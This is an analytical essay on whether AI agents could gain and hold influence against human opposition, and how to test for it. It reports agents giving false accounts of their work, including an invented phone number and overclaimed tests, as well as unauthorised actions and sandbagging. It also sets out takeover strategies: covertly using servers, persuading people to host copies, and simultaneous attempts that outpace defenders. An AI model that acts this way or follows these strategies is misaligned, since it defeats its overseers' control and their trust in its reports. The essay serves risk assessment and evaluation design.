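An agent might not need much understanding to gain influence. Enthusiasts and professionals used the Go AI KataGo for about three years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited its weaknesses until researchers trained a program to look for them. Fairly crude shortcuts can work on people too. The AI that out-argued champion debaters did so mostly by writing a lot very quickly. If most situations resemble those an agent trained in, a rule that worked in training will usually work.

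A shortcut fails more often when an adversary chooses the conditions. Suppose an agent misjudges one supplier in fifty. A healthy business can absorb that many bad deals if the agent meets suppliers at random. But if dishonest suppliers find out which offers it misjudges, they will make only those offers, and its 98% record will no longer predict its results. The same thing happened to KataGo when an attacker repeatedly built the ring that ordinary players almost never built.

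Shortcuts are therefore probably more useful for acquiring influence than for holding it. People who haven't noticed an agent, or don't mind it, have no reason to look for its weaknesses, but they do once it controls something valuable. Losses also do more lasting damage outside games. KataGo starts each game with an empty board even if it lost the last one, while the kiosk agent at the *Wall Street Journal* lost its entire stock.

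Opponents have to find the weakness first, which can take a lot of computing power. Training the program that learned the ring attack took about 14% as much as training KataGo itself, and the program needed a copy of KataGo to practise on. But opponents can practise on the models that most agents run on, because anyone can rent them, and whoever finds a trick can explain it to others. If thousands of agents run on the same model, the trick may work on all of them.

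### Would people pass the same test?

Richens and colleagues note that people often handle new tasks with rules of thumb, or by treating them like familiar ones. These shortcuts can fail. A property developer who has only worked in a rising market may believe she understands property, then lose everything when prices fall. Even experienced bank staff fall for fraud. People with similar gaps in their understanding still run companies and governments, so an agent doesn't need a complete understanding of the world to gain significant influence.

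A fairer test is to expose people and agents to the same changes and compare how they do. ARC-AGI-3 does roughly this, and Astra with its developer's harness did better on it than the typical person. But in Go, a program far stronger than any human lost to a trick that a novice can learn to avoid in a short conversation. There may be no general answer, because an agent can understand one area better than a person does and another much worse, and its average score won't show which areas are weak.

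People may also look more robust than they are. Wang and colleagues could play against the same frozen copy of KataGo as often as they liked. Nobody can do this to a chief executive, who would remember earlier attempts and refuse to continue. If it were possible, an attacker might find human weaknesses as strange as KataGo's. But being impossible to freeze and copy is an advantage in holding influence, whether or not it comes from understanding, and an agent that runs on a publicly available model lacks it.

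## How far could more capable agents get against opposition and uncertainty?

None of the agents described so far gained influence on the scale of a firm, and they rarely kept anything for long once people wanted it back. The best-known arguments that AI could take power are mostly older than these agents and concern more capable systems, so the failure of a shop run by a current agent doesn't refute them. But the arguments depend on claims about organisations, prediction and defence, and the agents' record is evidence about several of those claims.

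### The case for large influence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out a well-known version of the case, imagining an AI system with "cognitive superpowers". *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Karnofsky, 2022) summarises these as the abilities to design better AI, hack into software across the world, manipulate people, make a great deal of money, develop weapons and plan better than any human. Planning may matter most for holding influence, because a good enough planner would never make an attempt that people could detect and stop, so its opponents would have no failures to learn from.

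Joe Carlsmith's *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* (2022) summarises a longer report whose argument requires much less than this. The argument concerns systems that combine advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as research, business or hacking. It plans if it chooses and carries out steps towards a goal using a model of the world. It has strategic awareness if that model represents fairly accurately how gaining or losing power over people would affect its plans. A chess engine is superhuman at chess and plans ahead, but it models only the game. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had more of this combination than a chess engine does.

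Karnofsky thinks that even AI no smarter than people could defeat humanity, because there could be so many copies of it. Training a model takes far more computing than running it. His estimate assumes a human-level model that takes about $10^{30}$ calculations to train and $10^{14}$ calculations a second to run. If its developer used the same amount of computing to run copies for a year, or about $3.15 \times 10^7$ seconds, the number of copies would be

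$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14} \times 3.15 \times 10^{7}} \approx 3.2 \times 10^{8}$$

That is about 320 million workers, or more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. Both inputs are guesses, and an error in either changes the result in proportion. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gives a smaller number in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects developers to have enough computers by about 2027 to run millions of copies of a model, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. One million copies would do as much thinking as 10 to 100 million people, though he adds that they may have to wait for the physical world or for other software.

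Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that the copies want to overthrow humanity and would work together to do it. Their main problem would be that people could switch off the servers they run on. He suggests that they could persuade or threaten people into renting servers for them, or secretly use a company's servers while appearing to do the company's work. With those servers, they could earn money, buy more computers and recruit more people.

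The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes agency as a process that sustains itself, like a fire. Fire turns fuel into heat, which ignites more fuel, and an agent uses money, data and political power to get more of the same. He concludes that a slightly better agent would eventually win, just as a slightly hotter kind of fire, started in one corner of a burning city, would end up burning most of the city unless ordinary fire had already used up the nearby fuel.

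How soon the better agent catches up depends on how much better it is. Suppose it starts with a thousandth of its rivals' resources. If it grows by 20% a month and they grow by 10%, it catches up in about six and a half years. If it grows by 11% while its rivals still grow by 10%, it needs about 64 years. In both cases it must keep everything it earns, and its rivals must leave it alone.

### Power that comes from societies

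Katja Grace doubts that individual intelligence made humans powerful. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's power comes from knowledge that other people accumulated and from institutions such as banks, which let him cooperate with strangers. An AI system as intelligent as one human would, by itself, be in Alice's position.

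A more capable agent would probably have access to most human knowledge, since so much of it is online, but it might not have access to human institutions. What people can do in a society depends on whether they have a job, an income, citizenship and others' trust, and people may choose not to give these to AI systems. An agent's wages normally go to its owner, so the agent doesn't get richer by working well.

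Grace also points out that people often compare one machine with one person and then expect the machine to match a whole society. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann. An agent somewhat cleverer than von Neumann shouldn't be expected to invent a better weapon alone.

The reply is that copies can form organisations. About one in 3,000 of the AI copies Karnofsky describes would match the Manhattan Project's workforce in number. Grace concedes much of this, since her best guess is that AI systems would easily be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating.

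The evidence on whether agents can coordinate is mixed. In the vending machine competition, agents broke their agreements to gain a cent a bottle, but they ran on different models and had been told to beat one another. Copies with a shared goal may coordinate better. OpenAI's agents divided up the work at Hugging Face, but they also all misunderstood the scorer in the same way. A group of people from different backgrounds might have been more likely to question the plan.

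Forming an organisation also doesn't solve the problem of access. A company of 100,000 copies still needs someone to pay for its electricity, and if its owner collects the revenue, the copies have no more money than before. So the reply works only if the copies can get money or human allies of their own. Mythos 5 was a long way from this, as it couldn't raise enough money for a phone number.

Grace observes that one could make much the same argument about corporations, because they pursue goals, seek power and can do far more than any individual. Corporations cause harm, but humans have so far kept this harm under some control. One difference is that a corporation consists of people, who can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist. An organisation made up of copies of an AI might lack this check, although some of OpenAI's agents did refuse to take part.

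### The limits of prediction

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass people in many fields, including software engineering and hacking. But they doubt it will have much advantage in long-range strategy, because they think the world is too unpredictable for extra intelligence to help.

The arithmetic of chaotic systems shows why. If a small error in an agent's picture of the world doubles every $d$ days, a starting error of $e_0$ reaches the largest tolerable error $E$ after

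$$T = d \log_2 \frac{E}{e_0}$$

days. Making the starting picture 1,000 times more accurate extends $T$ by only about ten doubling times. If errors double every week, this huge improvement buys ten more weeks of useful prediction. Barak and Edelman don't claim that business and politics meet the full mathematical definition of chaos, only that they are similarly sensitive to small differences. Beyond some point, they argue, a sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb.

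They support this with scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average. The chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored only 0.85 above average, although they earned three times as much. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, one would expect leaders to have the highest scores.

This is fairly weak evidence. Chief executives may get their jobs through connections or ambition, and the data don't show how a much cleverer one would have performed. Their scores also rise with company size, from 0.4 standard deviations above average at the smallest firms to 0.85 at the largest, which suggests that intelligence helps to some extent. And differences between people may be a poor guide to how a system that can read every contract a company has signed would perform.

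Barak and Edelman then imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other consists entirely of AI. An AI adviser can justify a decision by its effect on something people can measure, such as market share. An AI chief executive's advantage would have to come from strategies too complicated to explain, like a chess engine's sacrifice of its queen, so the board would have to trust it blindly for years. Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible board would agree to that, or that such strategies would work outside games like chess.

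Parts of Barak and Edelman's essay are now dated. They argued that training agents by trial and reward gets much harder as tasks get longer. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, only about 0.6% of 100-step attempts earn a reward. But agents have since progressed from tasks that take a few minutes to tasks that take many hours. Barak and Edelman were also sceptical about manipulation, comparing it to talking a dog out of a bone, and AI has since out-argued debating champions. Their main claim, though, concerns strategies that take years, and nothing agents have done so far contradicts it. In recent tournaments, AI forecasters have roughly caught up with skilled humans but not far surpassed them, as one would expect if both were nearing a limit.

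But an agent can gain influence by reacting quickly, even if it can't see far ahead. Grace allows that agents might have substantial advantages over people with AI tools when a situation changes fast. At 50 times human speed, an agent does 40 hours of work in 48 minutes. In the persuasion experiments, AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when researchers limited its responses to human speed and length.

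Quick decisions also let a small advantage add up. An agent that wins 52% of its contests with a rival has about an 89% chance of winning most of 1,000 contests, but only about a 54% chance of winning most of five. A trader may make 1,000 decisions in a week, while a company may choose a new market five times in a decade. The reply is strong for trading, hacking and online argument, but weaker for running a company or a country, where an agent often has to wait for a supplier, a court or an election.

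### Who decides what AI systems may do

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a model's power depends partly on its capability and partly on what people and institutions let it do. For example, even if a model were an excellent surgeon, a hospital would still decide whether to let it operate. Institutions can demand tests, keep people in charge of important decisions and withdraw permission after an accident.

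Lack of trust gives employers another reason for caution. As Grace notes, a slightly misaligned agent does a slightly different job from the one its employer wants, and even a perfectly aligned agent is risky to employ if nobody can verify that it is aligned. An employer might therefore prefer a person with AI tools to an agent that does the job a little better.

Competition could weaken this caution. If one insurer lets an agent settle claims without review and cuts its prices, its rivals may have to do the same or lose customers. After several years, perhaps none of them would have enough staff left to settle claims by hand. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes a larger version of this pressure, in which companies and countries race to build superhuman AI for the power it would bring. It argues that people would probably have to let AI systems manage the resulting technologies as well.

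Institutions can also give away power without meaning to. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that AI systems already make decisions in effect, even where people formally have the last word, because the systems determine which options people see. A loan officer who always follows the credit score is an example. Similarly, the data analysts in Anthropic's experiment mostly used the methods that the agent argued for.

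However, competition also punishes firms that delegate too early. The *Wall Street Journal*'s kiosk lost all its stock, which would have helped a rival with a human cashier. The pressure to delegate should therefore be strongest where agents have become reliable, and weak where they still make basic mistakes, such as ordering eggs for a café with no stove. But a bad outcome may take years to appear, and a firm that saves money immediately could put its more careful rivals out of business before then.

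Even widespread delegation to agents wouldn't show that they had power against people's wishes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people may still be able to overrule or replace the system and revise the arrangement. Competition might lead people to give agents important positions, but whether agents could keep them depends on how hard they are to replace. That may depend more on the owner's lack of alternatives than on the agent's skill.

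### Defenders with AI of their own

People defending an institution can use AI too. In Grace's example, an agent that made pictures in 2022 would have been much faster than an artist of 2015, but hardly faster than an artist using the image generators of 2022. If people always have tools about as good as the agents, no agent gets a large lead. She imagines brilliant AI prosecutors facing brilliant AI defence lawyers, with verdicts much the same as before.

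Chess gives a reason to doubt that people with tools will always keep up with AI. In the 1990s and 2000s, a human and a chess engine together could consistently beat an engine alone. Barak and Edelman note that no major tournament for such teams seems to have been held since engines improved sharply, presumably because the human would no longer add anything. Kokotajlo expects that humans will also stop adding anything to teams with AI agents, which can use all the tools that people use. He compares the human in such a team to a passenger in a car, whose muscles don't help to move it. The defence against agents would then consist mostly of AI, and its success would depend on when people installed it and whether they could trust it.

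Timing can favour the attacker even if both sides have the same model. An agent that finds a flaw in widely used software can exploit it the same day, while defenders have to write a repair, test it and get thousands of organisations to install it. Barak and Edelman hope that AI will help people build software that is mathematically proven to be secure. This could help defenders for a long time, but only where they finished building and proving the software before an attack. Developers also tend to have their newest models before anyone else, so if an agent escaped from a developer, outside defenders might have only weaker tools to use against it.

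Karnofsky argues that spreading AI across many companies and governments wouldn't create the balance of power some people expect if the AI systems had goals different from humanity's and were willing to work together. The defenders' systems would then join the attack. He also doubts that early incidents would prompt people to act in time. He compares the situation to civil wars and revolutions, where people can go from not fighting to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together.

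This requires systems from different developers, with different training and perhaps different goals, to side with one another against the people who run them. There is little evidence of this so far. Among OpenAI's agents, one approved another's unauthorised action, but a few others sabotaged the transfer of private data. Copies of a single model could more plausibly side with one another, so a defender would be unwise to use one copy to guard another.

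Defenders don't always have to trust their AI, either. Barak and Edelman point out that checking a solution is often easier than finding it. A simple program can check a proof that a piece of software is secure, even if the AI that wrote the proof is hostile. Nothing similar can check an AI adviser's opinion that a rival's offer is genuine or that a suspicious login is harmless.

### The conquistadors

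*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) cites three historical conquests as evidence that a small group can overcome a large society. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and set out to conquer the Aztec empire, which had several million people. He took the emperor hostage in the capital, lost the city in an uprising, and returned to capture it in 1521. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and seized the emperor at their first meeting. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about 1,000 men, captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513.

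Kokotajlo argues that the Spanish and Portuguese conquerors had better technology than their opponents, but not overwhelmingly better. He thinks they also had an advantage in strategy and diplomacy, because they had practised this kind of conquest before and the people they attacked had never faced it. The conquerors learned much of what they needed along the way. He concludes only that a small AI takeover under mildly favourable conditions is less implausible than people sometimes think.

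Local allies did most of the fighting in Cortés's conquest of Mexico. At the final assault he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. Many groups under Aztec rule already resented it, and Cortés united these groups and later betrayed them. Kokotajlo suggests an AI equivalent in which people with AI advisers defeat other people and the advisers gradually become the real rulers. This is easier to imagine than a war between people and machines, and it fits the evidence that agents have more influence as advisers than as outsiders.

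People disagree about how much disease contributed to the conquests. In a comment on the essay, Matthew Barnett argues that it was the main cause. Smallpox had killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, which led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Barnett adds that Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late 19th century, which he attributes to Africans' immunity to the same diseases. Kokotajlo replies that disease played no part in Afonso's success and that Cortés had captured the emperor and found allies before smallpox reached the Aztecs. He says the Spanish would still have been vastly outnumbered even if disease had killed 90% of the population.

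The last reply depends on whether a society that loses 90% of its people loses only 90% of its power. Barnett thinks it loses far more, because the chain of command collapses and the survivors can't organise a defence. But 90% may be too high, and Kokotajlo thinks about half had died by the time of the conquests. He first accepted that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, then withdrew this after reading three long history books. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he says the reading hadn't changed his overall opinion.

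Kokotajlo denies that he picked the cases because they succeeded. He argues that three such conquests from one small region within a few decades are too many for coincidence, and that there weren't many failures. He also says he predicted a third case from the first two and then found Afonso. But he was looking for another success, so his search would miss failures. Pánfilo de Narváez, whose force Cortés had defeated in Mexico, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survived. Afonso also failed to capture Aden in 1513. Estimating how often small expeditions succeeded would require counting all of them.

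The surviving accounts may also exaggerate the conquerors' cunning. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish writers, in their letters and memoirs, presented the conquest as a just war and the local people as childlike. These writers had good reason to credit themselves with skill and say less about their allies.

The conquests are better evidence about acquiring influence than about holding it. Even with reinforcements, the Spanish didn't secure the Inca lands until 1572, 40 years after Pizarro arrived. An agent acting against its developer wouldn't have a kingdom to reinforce it. If the agent runs on the developer's servers, the developer can also study copies of it in advance and cut off its computing power, advantages the Aztecs didn't have against Cortés. Still, the cases are good evidence that a group can win without starting with more resources than its opponents.

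### Three hundred attempts

An agent might not need to be good at gaining influence if it can keep trying. If each attempt has a chance $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 independent attempts succeeds is 95%. To reduce that to 5%, defenders would have to cut the chance per attempt to about 1 in 5,800.

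But failures usually have consequences. Suppose that each failed attempt has a chance $c$ of alerting people, who then stop the whole campaign. With no limit on the number of attempts, the chance that the agent succeeds before they stop it is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)c}$$

If $c$ is 5%, this is only 17%. The agent gets about 17 attempts on average, so most of the 300 never happen.

Influence may also have to last to be useful. At the 95% monthly survival rate used in an earlier example, 29% of positions last two years, so the chance that an attempt leads to two years of influence is about 0.3%. The table shows how the result changes with these assumptions.

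| Assumption | Chance of success within 300 attempts |
|---|---|
| Failures have no consequences | 95% |
| Each failure has a 1% chance of ending the campaign | 50% |
| Each failure has a 5% chance of ending the campaign | 17% |
| Each failure has a 10% chance of ending the campaign | 9% |
| Failures have no consequences, but the position must last two years | 58% |
| Each failure has a 5% chance of ending the campaign, and the position must last two years | 6% |

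In the last row, a position that the agent gains and then loses counts as a failure.

Real defenders sometimes stop everything after one alert. The UK AI Security Institute did so, but only after days of unsanctioned actions, so each action probably had a low chance of being discovered. Defenders can also do less about an agent whose computers they can't reach.

Simultaneous attempts would partly avoid the problem. If 300 copies act in the same hour, defenders can't learn of the first failure in time to stop the rest. The chance of at least one success would return to 95% if the attempts were independent, but attempts by copies of one model on similar targets probably aren't. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the defences have a weakness that lets each attempt succeed 2% of the time, and a 50% chance that they have none. The average success rate is still 1%, but 300 attempts now have only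 about a 50% chance of at least one success, and further attempts barely raise it.

An agent could also learn from its failures, which would raise its chances over time. This helps most when attempts take few resources and can be made in private, such as testing an attack on its own copy of some software, and less when each attempt involves a person who may remember the last one. The 95% figure is therefore more realistic for breaking into one of many computer systems than for taking control of a company, where an attempt could take months and a failure would be hard to hide.

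### Where the sides disagree

Grace and Karnofsky agree more than their conclusions suggest. Grace accepts that AI systems together as capable as a million human civilisations could probably take over the world, and thinks that systems slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't. Karnofsky's copies fall somewhere between these levels. A more important disagreement is about how much of the systems' labour would serve their own ends. In one of the futures Grace describes, nearly all of it goes to tasks people set. People might then have decades to learn how to deal with small attempts to gain power, but they might never get that experience if most of the copies secretly shared a goal.

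Barak and Edelman disagree with Bostrom about how much an advantage in planning helps over several years. A system that is far better than people at hour-long tasks might be only slightly better at choosing a strategy for a decade. The advantage could also differ between fields, because errors in a plan may grow more slowly in engineering, where people can test each part, than in politics, where opponents react to the plan.

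Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to remain able to refuse to delegate to AI agents, while those who fear a race expect competition to weaken that ability. Both could be right about different institutions. A trading firm can lose business to rivals that delegate more, whereas a court has no such rivals. The dispute is partly about how many important decisions are made by organisations that face such competition, and whether those organisations could still replace their agents after relying on them for ten years.

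How far an agent can get against its owner's wishes depends heavily on how soon people notice and whether they can still switch it off. A 1% chance of success per attempt is alarming if almost nobody notices the failures, but much less so if one failure in ten ends the agent's campaign. The chance that a failure ends the campaign will differ between a developer that monitors its agents closely and a small company that lets one handle its email. Today's agents mostly run on computers that their developers or owners control, which makes them easier to switch off. Defenders would lose much of this advantage if agents could pay for their own computers or find people willing to run them.

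## How would one test whether an agent can reliably gain and hold influence?

We can so far only guess how likely an agent's attempt to gain influence is to succeed, and how likely a failed attempt is to get the agent caught. Most tests of agents also end before anyone tries to take back what the agent has gained. A better test could measure some of these probabilities.

### The quality of the existing evidence

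Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, assessed 19 studies for evidence of eight properties that could help an AI system escape its developers' control, including agency, persuasion, autonomous replication and strategic deception. Some studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 assessments. In each, three of the researchers separately rated three kinds of validity as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority rating counted.

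Driving tests illustrate the three kinds of validity. A written exam on traffic signs has poor construct validity as a test of driving, because it measures knowledge of signs instead. A test that covers only parking has poor content validity, because parking is a small part of driving. A test on empty streets could cover every manoeuvre and still have poor external validity if people who pass it can't cope with rush hour.

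Studies of AI have the same problems. A model may seem to recognise a test when it has only memorised the questions from its training data, which is a failure of construct validity. The two persuasion studies each covered a narrow part of persuasion, and one used such similar participants, under such controlled conditions, that its results may not hold in ordinary life. External validity was the weakest of the three overall, with 24 of the 25 assessments rating it "proceed with caution" and the other rating it "insufficient".

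Uuk and colleagues conclude that loss of control is "weakly plausible". The label describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. A very likely danger would get the same label if the only evidence for it came from seriously flawed studies.

One study found that AI systems could replicate autonomously, and another found that they fell short on the component tasks, so the scoring rules classed this property as "speculative". The findings may conflict less than they seem to, because one study tested a few joined-up scenarios and the other tested many separate tasks. An agent could be able to copy itself onto a computer it already controls but unable to pay for a new one.

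The labels also depend a lot on the raters. All three agreed on only 60% of the ratings, although nearly all the disagreements were by one step. Uuk and colleagues estimate that stricter raters would have rated six of the eight properties "speculative", while more generous ones would have rated agency and strategic deception "highly plausible".

The studies covered systems available up to mid-2025, so the review can't show what the agents that broke into Hugging Face a year later could do. Only seven of the 25 assessments concern agency, persuasion or replication, the properties most closely related to gaining and holding influence.

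Zhu and Cai (2026) reach a compatible conclusion in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of newer research, up to the end of August 2026, on agents that use software, deal with people, inhabit simulated worlds or control robots. They find good evidence that agents can now act in many more places, but much weaker evidence that agents reliably finish the job, recover from mistakes and stay within their authority. The distinction is useful because a bank login or a robot arm lets an agent do more without making it any better at choosing what to do, so an agent with more access than last year's may be no more capable. Zhu and Cai picked representative examples and don't claim to have measured a trend across the whole field.

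### Tests in real settings

Some researchers have tried to improve external validity by giving agents long tasks in the real world. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue for using a small number of such tasks and studying the agent's logs closely instead of relying on a single score. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested.

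In the first experiment, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a simple iPhone app and get it into the App Store. It wrote a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy and completed Apple's forms in about 45 minutes, at a cost of $25. Apple approved the app ten days later. In the meantime, the agent spent about $975 checking whether Apple had replied, though partway through, without prompting, it found a way to cut the hourly cost from $35 to $3.

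People stepped in five times. Four were due to Apple's rules, the researchers' own safeguards or a software crash, and the fifth happened because the agent couldn't find login details it already had. According to the logs, the agent also gave Apple an invented phone number. The finished app has a sound switch that does nothing, and its App Store screenshots have formatting errors.

This is good evidence that an agent can get through a fairly tedious bureaucracy with little help. It is much weaker evidence that it can gain influence, because an app gives its maker very little influence unless people use it. There was also only one run, and the reviewers raised no substantive objections, so the agent never had to change anyone's mind.

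AI Village, a project of the research group AI Digest, comes closer to testing influence. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* describes how 19 models pursued 16 goals between April and December 2025. Each model had its own computer and internet access, and they all shared a group chat. While people could join the chat, the agents raised about $2,000 for charity and got 23 people to come to an event in a San Francisco park. After the organisers closed the chat to people, the agents recruited 39 participants for an experiment they had designed, though it had no control group. Their most popular newsletter gained 98 subscribers in a week.

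In 2026 the organisers repeated the charity task with newer models and no people in the chat. AI Digest's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) reports that the agents did more impressive work, including several websites and a promotional video, but raised less money. It attributes this partly to the lack of human help and partly to the fading novelty of an AI-run fundraiser. Both explanations suggest that the 2025 total overstated what the agents could do by themselves, which would have been easy to miss without the second attempt.

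The project provides little evidence about whether agents can hold influence. The newsletter had 106 subscribers when Tekofsky's report appeared, so it had kept its audience, but nobody was trying to take that audience away. The agents' customers and readers were also often viewers of the project, an advantage that a stranger's newsletter wouldn't start with. Tekofsky calls the results existence proofs, which show that an agent can do something but not how often it would.

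### Designing a better test

A better test needs an uncertain outcome that people care about. For example, evaluators might recruit 200 volunteers into an online community, give them £10,000 to spend on a local project and let them elect a treasurer. An agent would join as an ordinary member. The volunteers would know that some members were AI agents, but not which ones.

Before each run, the evaluators would randomly assign the agent one of two goals, getting the money spent on a library or getting it spent on a park, and write down what counts as success. The goal must be random because the members might prefer the library anyway. Suppose they choose the library 70% of the time when the agent wants the library and 45% of the time when it wants the park. The agent's influence is then the 25-point difference, which an evaluator who tested only the library goal would have greatly overestimated.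 Anthropic used the same method when it randomly chose which option its agent would recommend to data analysts.

Everyone who competes for the treasurer's post would start with a new account, no followers and the same amount of money. The agent's running costs should come out of that money. Otherwise it could win by spending $1,000 on computing to do something a person would do for $50.

An agent that succeeds in one kind of community may have learned a trick that works only in online votes, so the evaluators would test it in several unrelated settings, such as a market with rival businesses and a practice computer network with defenders. They should hide some of these settings from developers before the test because, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, any task precise enough to serve as a benchmark is also precise enough to train on.

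Once the agent has gained a position, other people or agents should try to remove it. The evaluators could pay a few members for every week that the agent isn't treasurer, and let them practise against copies of it. Ordinary volunteers might never find the agent's weaknesses, since researchers found KataGo's only by training a program to look for them. The opponents would wait a month before acting, so that the evaluators could compare how long the agent keeps its position with and without opposition.

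A run should last several months. An agent can win an election in a week by promising different things to different people, but those people take longer to compare what they were promised.

The evaluators would also need baselines. Some runs would put a person in the agent's place, with the same budget and ordinary AI tools. Others would use a program that follows a simple rule, such as promising to spend the money on whatever is ahead in the polls. A member who chooses at random would show how often chance alone succeeds. Luna's shop in San Francisco, in effect a field trial, had none of these baselines.

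People will sometimes have to help the agent, and evaluators should record every instance, though it's harder to decide which help matters. If the task is to write an app, a person can reasonably solve a CAPTCHA for the agent, because that has nothing to do with writing an app. But if the evaluation is testing whether an agent could gain influence on its own, solving the CAPTCHA is part of the task. Evaluators could report results with and without such help, since a real agent might have a human accomplice. They should also name the exact model, harness and permissions. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, note that "agent" has no standard definition, which makes evaluations hard to compare.

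The test would score acquiring, holding and exercising influence separately. The score for acquiring could be the share of runs in which the agent becomes treasurer, and the score for holding could be the share of those runs in which it is still treasurer after three months of opposition. The score for exercising would be how much the agent's goal changes how the community spends the money.

If an agent rarely wins the election, the evaluators would have few chances to test whether it can stay in office. In some runs, they would therefore appoint it treasurer at the start and then ask the members to take the post back.

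All three scores should come from votes and bank records, because agents' own reports are unreliable. In AI Village, Claude Opus 4 claimed to have completed over 50 tests when it had done only a fraction of them.

### Telling skill from luck and shortcuts

The same overall score could come from skill, luck or a narrow shortcut, but the pattern of results would differ.

| What the evaluators compare | Skill | Luck | Narrow shortcut |
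|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs in a familiar setting | Success in most runs | A few successes, about as many as chance predicts | Success in most runs |
| Settings the agent hasn't seen | Still well ahead of the simple rule | Still level with chance | Level with the simple rule or worse |
| Opponents who have practised | Some losses, then fewer as the agent adapts | Quick loss of most positions | Repeated losses to the same trick |
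| A change of goal | Outcomes follow the new goal | Outcomes follow neither goal | Outcomes follow only the kinds of goal the agent trained on |

Results would probably be mixed, and the baselines would help to interpret them. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of runs in familiar settings and 40% in new ones. If people's success rate also falls, from 70% to 35%, the new settings are harder, and the agent has kept its small lead. If people stay at 70%, a much better explanation is that the agent relied on a shortcut that works less well in new settings.

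A single enormous win should count as weak evidence of reliability, for the same reason that Truth Terminal's fortune did. Evaluators could limit the effect of such wins by scoring each run as a success or failure and separately reporting the amounts won.

### How many runs would be enough

Even a perfect record may show less than one would expect. If an agent's true failure rate is $f$, its chance of getting through $n$ independent runs without a failure is

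$$(1-f)^n$$

An agent with a 10% failure rate has about a 4% chance ($0.9^{30}$) of completing 30 runs without a failure. So an agent that never fails in 30 runs probably has a failure rate below 10%, but it could still fail one time in 15. Roughly, after $n$ runs without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below $3/n$. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, evaluators would need about 300 runs without a failure, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

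Realistic tests are hard to repeat hundreds of times. Running the App Store experiment 300 times, at roughly $1,000 a run, would cost $300,000 and leave Apple with 300 apps to review. If each run in the online community lasted six months, 300 runs would take 150 years one after another. Running them all at the same time would require 60,000 volunteers.

Repeating runs in the same settings also doesn't show how an agent would do in new ones. If an agent succeeds in all five kinds of setting that the evaluators try, even over 1,000 runs in each, the same formula shows only that it would probably fail in fewer than 45% of similar settings. With a fixed budget, evaluators would often learn more by adding a setting than by repeating an old one.

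The formula is just as important when the ability is dangerous and the agent never succeeds during testing. An agent with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 74% chance of failing all 30 runs of a test, so evaluators might wrongly conclude that it can't do the task. To rule out rare successes, they would need many more runs, or tests of the separate steps, where success is more common and easier to measure.

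### Agents that seem less capable than they are

These calculations assume that the agent shows its real ability, but a poor harness can hide it. In AI Village, Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks unable to list a product for sale because it kept clicking in the wrong place. The same model might have listed the product in minutes with a tool that sent its instructions directly to the shop's software. Evaluators should therefore give several teams time and money to improve the prompts and the harness before the test, then use the best version. Otherwise, the result would be outdated as soon as someone wrote a better prompt.

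A model could also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It might do this if a high score would lead its developer to restrict it. The evidence for sandbagging is weak so far. Uuk and colleagues assessed two sandbagging studies and rated both "speculative", one because it may not have measured what it was meant to and the other because its conditions were too unrealistic. But sandbagging would be a serious problem for a test of influence, because an agent that did it well would look harmless.

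Testers could give the agent the same task with different explanations of what a high score would lead to. If it does well when told that a high score will get it released, but badly when told that a high score will get it restricted, it is probably holding back. It would also be suspicious if an agent failed easy tasks but passed harder ones of the same kind. Neither check would catch an agent that underperforms consistently.

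Agents may also behave differently in a test because they recognise it as one. The studies up to mid-2025 gave slightly more evidence against than for the idea that models understand their own situation, but that conclusion has since become harder to defend. Tekofsky reports that agents in late 2025 more often assumed they were in training or a test, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote of the date "in this simulation" while working on the real internet.

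Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that it was in an evaluation. They argue that this does little harm to a test of ability, because an agent that publishes an app has shown that it can, whatever it believed at the time. I think this holds for successes but not for failures, since an agent that recognises a test could fail deliberately. Their instructions may also have affected how the agent succeeded. The researchers had told it that avoidable requests for help would count against it, and they suspect this is partly why it invented a phone number.

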